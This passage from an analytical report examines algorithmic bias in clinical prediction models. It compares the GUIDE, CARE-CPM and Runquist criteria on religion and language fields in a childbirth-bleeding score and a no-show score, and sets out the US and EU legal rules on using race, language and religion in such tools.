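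*Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias* recommends involving patients and communities at every stage of an algorithm's life cycle. For a religion field, that would mean consulting members of the religions concerned and telling them what the score is for.

### Three checklists

Checklists make some of these questions routine. GUIDE, the consensus statement by Ladin and colleagues, has 31 items on developing and using clinical prediction models, and treats bias and fairness as separate issues. For non-polar decisions, it recommends assessing what including race adds, and for rationing, whether including race reduces disparities.

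CARE-CPM is for people who review published models. Siddique, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Critical Appraisal for Racial and Ethnic Equity in Clinical Prediction Models Extension*, designed it as an addition to PROBAST, a standard tool for judging the risk of bias in such studies. Its ten questions cover:

- whether the racial categories were consistent, and whether they matched those used where the model is tested
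- whether the patients resembled those the model is meant for
- whether the developers gave a reason for using race
- whether they reported missing data and incomplete follow-up by group
- whether the label avoided biased substitutes, such as cost for need
- whether each group had enough outcomes to test the model, and how well the model performed in each
- whether the method allowed for deaths from other causes

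When the team tried an early version on the older American heart-risk formula, the overall rating did not change, because the formula's risk of bias was already rated high under PROBAST. But the extra questions highlighted that the formula did not allow for deaths from other causes, so it may have overestimated heart risk, particularly for Black Americans.

The draft also had a question about whether a model used race as a stand-in for something developers could measure better. Nine experts scored each draft question out of ten, and their scores varied most on this one (average 7.5, standard deviation 2.9). It is no longer a separate question in the final version. Reviewers instead check whether the developers gave a clear reason for using race, and better calibration is one of the suggested reasons. Developers can therefore meet this requirement without looking for a more direct measure.

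The newest criteria, from the November 2026 viewpoint *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026), cover when to keep race or ancestry in a model. They are meant for the leaders who decide which AI tools a health system buys. Runquist also supplies a pre-purchase equity checklist and sample contract clauses, and urges leaders to demand transparency from vendors. This could have helped in the case of Epic's no-show model. The criteria do not cover language or religion, and Runquist acknowledges that most of the evidence is about bias against Black patients.

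### Two fields, two scores

To compare the methods, suppose a hospital has two scores. One predicts death from bleeding in childbirth, and doctors use it to plan blood-saving treatment. The other predicts missed appointments, and a clinic uses it for double booking. The developers are considering adding a religion field and a language field to each. Path-specific fairness and the direct-measure approach apply to any marker, but GUIDE and CARE-CPM were written for race, so their two columns are an extrapolation.

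| Field and score | Path-specific fairness | Direct measure | GUIDE | CARE-CPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion, bleeding | Allow the path through refusal of blood | Use "declines red cells" | Leave out if refusals are on record | Give a reason; too few deaths to test |
| Language, bleeding | Depends on whether harm from poor communication may count | Use "interpreter needed" | Keep if it still adds information and changes decisions | Give a reason; test each group |
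| Religion, double booking | Block | Ask which dates are unsuitable | Leave out unless it reduces disparities | Give a reason; test each group |
| Language, double booking | Block | Record whether the reminder was in the patient's language | Leave out unless it reduces disparities | Give a reason; test each group |

For religion and bleeding, the first three methods lead to largely the same conclusion. Once the model has a reliable record of who refuses blood, religion adds nothing through refusal of blood, and the hospital can leave it out. CARE-CPM is stricter about evidence. Siddique and colleagues cite a recommendation of at least 100 events for testing a model, and they want enough events in each group. At the New York study's death rate of one in 373, a test would need about 37,000 Witnesses who refuse blood to expect 100 deaths. Any precise estimate for Witnesses is therefore doubtful,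 but doctors should still plan for a patient who refuses blood.

Path-specific fairness can do the most harm in the case of language and bleeding. Developers might block the path through poor communication because it is unfair. The score would then understate the risk of patients whom poor communication puts in danger, as when the predicted risk in the earlier example fell from 19% to 13%. Doctors planning treatment need the higher figure. A hospital that wants to know how much harm its poor communication causes can calculate the lower figure separately.

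The direct measure fails for double booking. If the clinic sends reminders only in English and patients who can't read them miss more appointments, a field for "reminder not in the patient's language" would predict missed appointments better than the language field does. But the clinic would then double-book patients because of its own mistake. The two methods that take the purpose into account avoid this. Path-specific fairness would block the path through the English-only reminders, and GUIDE would treat double booking as a polar decision, since a patient is plainly worse off sharing a slot. A model with the new field could still pass CARE-CPM, because none of its ten questions is about what the clinic will do with the score.

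If the clinic used the same score to decide whom to phone, it would have little reason to block that path. It would want to call a patient who couldn't read the reminder, and the caller would need the language field to know which language to speak.

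## What the law says about using language, religion and race

The main US law against discrimination in health care is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. It bars health programs that get federal money, including nearly every hospital, from discriminating by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. It does not protect religion. Language is not listed either, but it is still largely protected.

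Language comes under national origin. Regulations from HHS, the federal health department, define national origin to include a group's linguistic characteristics as well as where a person or their ancestors came from. The Supreme Court had already connected the two in *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), when it ruled that San Francisco's schools had broken civil rights law by failing to help Chinese-speaking pupils who couldn't follow lessons in English. But courts don't always treat language as equivalent to national origin, and have allowed some English-only rules for bilingual employees.

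Hospitals and other health organisations must take reasonable steps to give each person with limited English meaningful access to care, as the National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, explains (NHeLP, 2025). The regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* also requires language help to be free, accurate and timely. Using the language field to book an interpreter is therefore one way to obey the law, even though it treats patients differently by language.

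Section 1557 does not cover religion because Congress took its forbidden grounds from four older laws, none of which includes it. The law covering race, color and national origin is Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which applies to anyone who receives federal funds. Other parts of that Act, on employment and on places such as hotels and restaurants, do include religion. A patient who gets worse care for being a Jehovah's Witness has no claim under Section 1557 on that ground alone, but may have one under state law or, at a public hospital, under the Constitution. Title VI may also apply when religion overlaps with ancestry, as it does for many Jewish and Sikh patients.

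### The 2024 rule on decision tools

In May 2024, HHS issued a rule that applies Section 1557 to prediction models. The relevant part, 45 CFR 92.210, has three paragraphs, which AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* reproduces:

- (a) A health organisation must not discriminate through its use of "patient care decision support tools".
- (b) It must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability.
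- (c) For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

Paragraph (a) took effect in July 2024 and the other two in May 2025. All three apply to the hospitals and insurers that use a tool. Software developers have separate duties under another HHS rule, and a hospital that builds its own model may have to follow both rules.

HHS explained in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, that the rule covers paper flowcharts and simple formulas as well as AI, and also tools that insurers use to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. It does not cover patient scheduling that is unrelated to clinical decisions. A no-show model used for double booking is therefore probably outside 92.210, although a lawyer could argue that long waits affect care. Section 1557 itself still applies to the clinic. Because the tools change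 often and notices cost money, HHS decided not to make hospitals tell patients which tools they use, so a patient harmed by a model may never learn that one was used.

Whether paragraph (b) covers a model depends on what the model's inputs "measure". A race field measures race. It is less clear whether a preferred-language field measures national origin, but a cautious hospital would assume that it does. Deleting the race field does not necessarily exempt a model from (b) and (c), because a model that still uses age or sex has to be identified, and paragraph (c) then applies to any discrimination that results from its use. If a model has none of these inputs, only the general ban in (a) applies, even if the model can infer race from the wording of the notes.

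What counts as a reasonable effort depends on the organisation. *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a guidance letter from HHS's civil rights office, expects more from a large hospital with an IT department than from a small practice. Its suggestions include asking vendors for a list of inputs, checking whether the output changes with a patient's recorded race, and letting staff override the tool. The letter calls race "more suspect" than age, which is more likely to have a clinical purpose, but it does not compare language with either.

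In one of its examples, a hospital that keeps using the old kidney formula must make reasonable efforts to ensure that patients entered as "Black" don't get fewer referrals or transplant listings than they would if entered as "non-Black". The fair-use test instead compares how accurate the predictions are. The difference matters for the fracture calculator FRAX, which gives Black women a much lower estimate than White women with the same answers. Some Black women would therefore qualify for bone drugs only if the doctor entered "White". By the reasoning of the kidney example, a hospital might have to act on that gap even if the lower estimate is more accurate.

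In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity, but HHS confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that the other provisions remain in force. A full rewrite is still possible. CHLPI (2025), a health law centre at Harvard, expected one soon after the change of administration, mainly over gender identity and sexual orientation.

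### Different treatment and unequal effect

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, treating people differently because of their group, from disparate impact, where a practice applied to everyone harms one group more. Where the law allows impact claims, they don't require proof of intent, but an unequal effect is not automatically illegal. The organisation can usually defend itself by showing that it needs the practice and that no less harmful alternative would work as well.

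A developer can face a complaint whether or not a model includes race. If the lung-screening model includes it, a clinic may offer a scan to a Black smoker and refuse one to a White smoker who gave the same answers, and the White smoker can complain of different treatment. If the developer removes race, far fewer African Americans qualify, and those who lose their scan can complain of the effect on their group. The remedy proposed by Landy and colleagues, which gives minority patients the better of two results, is probably the hardest version to defend against a claim of different treatment, because its purpose is fairness and the developer can't justify it as a way to make the prediction more accurate.

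In 2025, Executive Order 14281 made it national policy to eliminate impact claims as far as possible, and the Department of Justice (2025) rewrote its Title VI regulations to carry out the order. HHS followed on 23 July 2026 with a rule that took effect immediately. According to *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, by LeadingAge, an association of services for older people, HHS removed the ban on methods that have a discriminatory effect. It also removed a provision that let organisations give special consideration to race or national origin to reach groups they were not serving adequately. A clinic could previously have cited that provision to justify using race to choose whom to phone.

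HHS argues that Title VI forbids only intentional discrimination, and that rules about unequal effects pushed organisations to make decisions by race so that their statistics would look right. This worry is reasonable for prediction models. The simulation by Ladin and colleagues showed that even a perfectly accurate formula can miss a much larger share of cases in one group than in another. A hospital that feared a lawsuit over such a gap might set different thresholds by race and make its decisions worse.

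Supporters of impact claims reply that neutral choices can do serious harm without anyone intending it. Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI* argues that lawmakers knew this when they designed federal programmes, and NHeLP warns that discriminatory effects in health care will become harder to identify and remedy. For example, the algorithm that used cost as a measure of need enrolled far too few Black patients. This could have happened without anyone wanting to exclude them, so a test of intent would probably have missed the problem. This seems to me the stronger argument for clinical models, whose developers rarely mean any harm, provided that unequal error rates alone don't count as proof.

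HHS will still consider statistical disparities, together with other evidence, when it investigates whether discrimination was intentional. A hospital that keeps using a model after an audit has shown harm is therefore in a weaker legal position than one that never did an audit, which gives hospitals worried about liability a reason to avoid audits.

It is unsettled whether impact claims survive under Section 1557. LeadingAge notes that the July rule changes only the Title VI regulations, and the Milbank article describes Section 1557 as following the same impact model. Opponents can answer that Section 1557 borrows its grounds and enforcement from Title VI. Courts disagreed about this even before 2025. Private lawsuits matter more now that the government has reduced its enforcement. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court barred individuals from bringing impact claims under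 Title VI. CHLPI reports that most legal experts think individuals can sue under Section 1557, but that doesn't settle which kinds of claim they can bring.

The plaintiff in *Sandoval* challenged Alabama's policy of giving its driving test only in English. Many complaints about language are similar, in that everyone gets the same service but some people can't understand it. LanguageLine's *DOJ Scales Back Title VI Civil Rights Protections* cites a Justice Department manual that treats a failure to provide meaningful access as intentional discrimination, which would still allow such complaints. LanguageLine sells interpreting services, so it has an interest in that reading. The duty to provide language help under Section 1557 comes from a separate regulation and does not depend on that reading.

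Using race explicitly in a model now looks riskier than it did in 2024. HHS (2026) found in September that admissions at Duke University's medical school violated Title VI and Section 1557. Applicants compete for scarce places, so the case is more relevant to models used to ration care than to a statin calculator. A health system that keeps race in a model would be wise to write down its reasons beforehand, and Runquist's criteria could help.

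### When Medicare stops asking

In July 2025, Medicare decided to stop collecting race and ethnicity on federal forms. Hospitals can still record both in their own files, but national comparisons need the same information from every provider. Amal Trivedi, a researcher quoted by Brown University, warns that such changes affect the ability to follow health trends and measure clinical performance. The simulated changes in dialysis ratings are one example of such an effect.

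Missing data on group membership can hide a large gap in how well a model works for different groups. Suppose a model misses 30% of cases in a minority group and 10% in everyone else, and the minority accounts for a fifth of all cases. An auditor who sees only the overall miss rate would see 14%, the same as if the model missed 14% of cases in both groups.

An auditor who guesses each patient's group from their name and address will measure only part of the gap. Suppose the true rates are 30% for the minority and 10% for the majority. If 60% of the cases the auditor assigns to the minority belong to it, and so do 10% of the cases assigned to the majority, the measured rates would be 22% and 12%, and the gap would look half as large as it is. The lack of recorded group data also weakens the enforcement that remains, because HHS can't use a statistical disparity as evidence of intent if nobody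 has the data to calculate it.

### Europe

European law puts the three markers in a different order.

| Marker | Ground under Section 1557 | Specially protected data in the EU | EU ban on discrimination in health care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Religion | No | Yes | Left mainly to national law |
| Language | Usually, as national origin | Only if it reveals a listed trait | Only as part of ethnic origin |

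Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations from processing data that reveal ethnic origin or religious belief unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and processing that is necessary for diagnosis or care and done under professional secrecy. A hospital can therefore record that a patient is a Jehovah's Witness to plan an operation. But the GDPR also limits data to what the purpose requires. A religion field that slightly improves a model would be hard to justify if an entry such as "declines red cells" worked as well. That entry is also sensitive, because it concerns health and may reveal belief, but it is much more clearly connected to care.

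Language is not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data which indirectly reveal a sensitive fact get the same protection. In that case, a partner's name could reveal someone's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, "Romani" in the language field could count as data on ethnic origin, while "English" usually would not.

The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, which covers health care, forbids neutral practices that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless the organisation can show that they are an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. HHS has abandoned this approach under Title VI. The EU's Court of Justice treats language as one of several signs of ethnic origin, and has held that one sign alone does not establish it.

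Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 lets providers of high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices and emergency triage tools, process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties and document why they needed it. This permission does not by itself allow a developer to add religion as an input to a model.

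In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, and delaying the rules for high-risk systems. Developers should check the current consolidated text before relying on the original conditions or dates.

The 2024 text also requires providers to delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if the permitted storage period ends. This rule suits a single check before release better than the repeated checks a model needs as the patient population changes. A hospital that wanted to look for new bias two years later would need a legal basis for using its own records of ethnicity or religion again.
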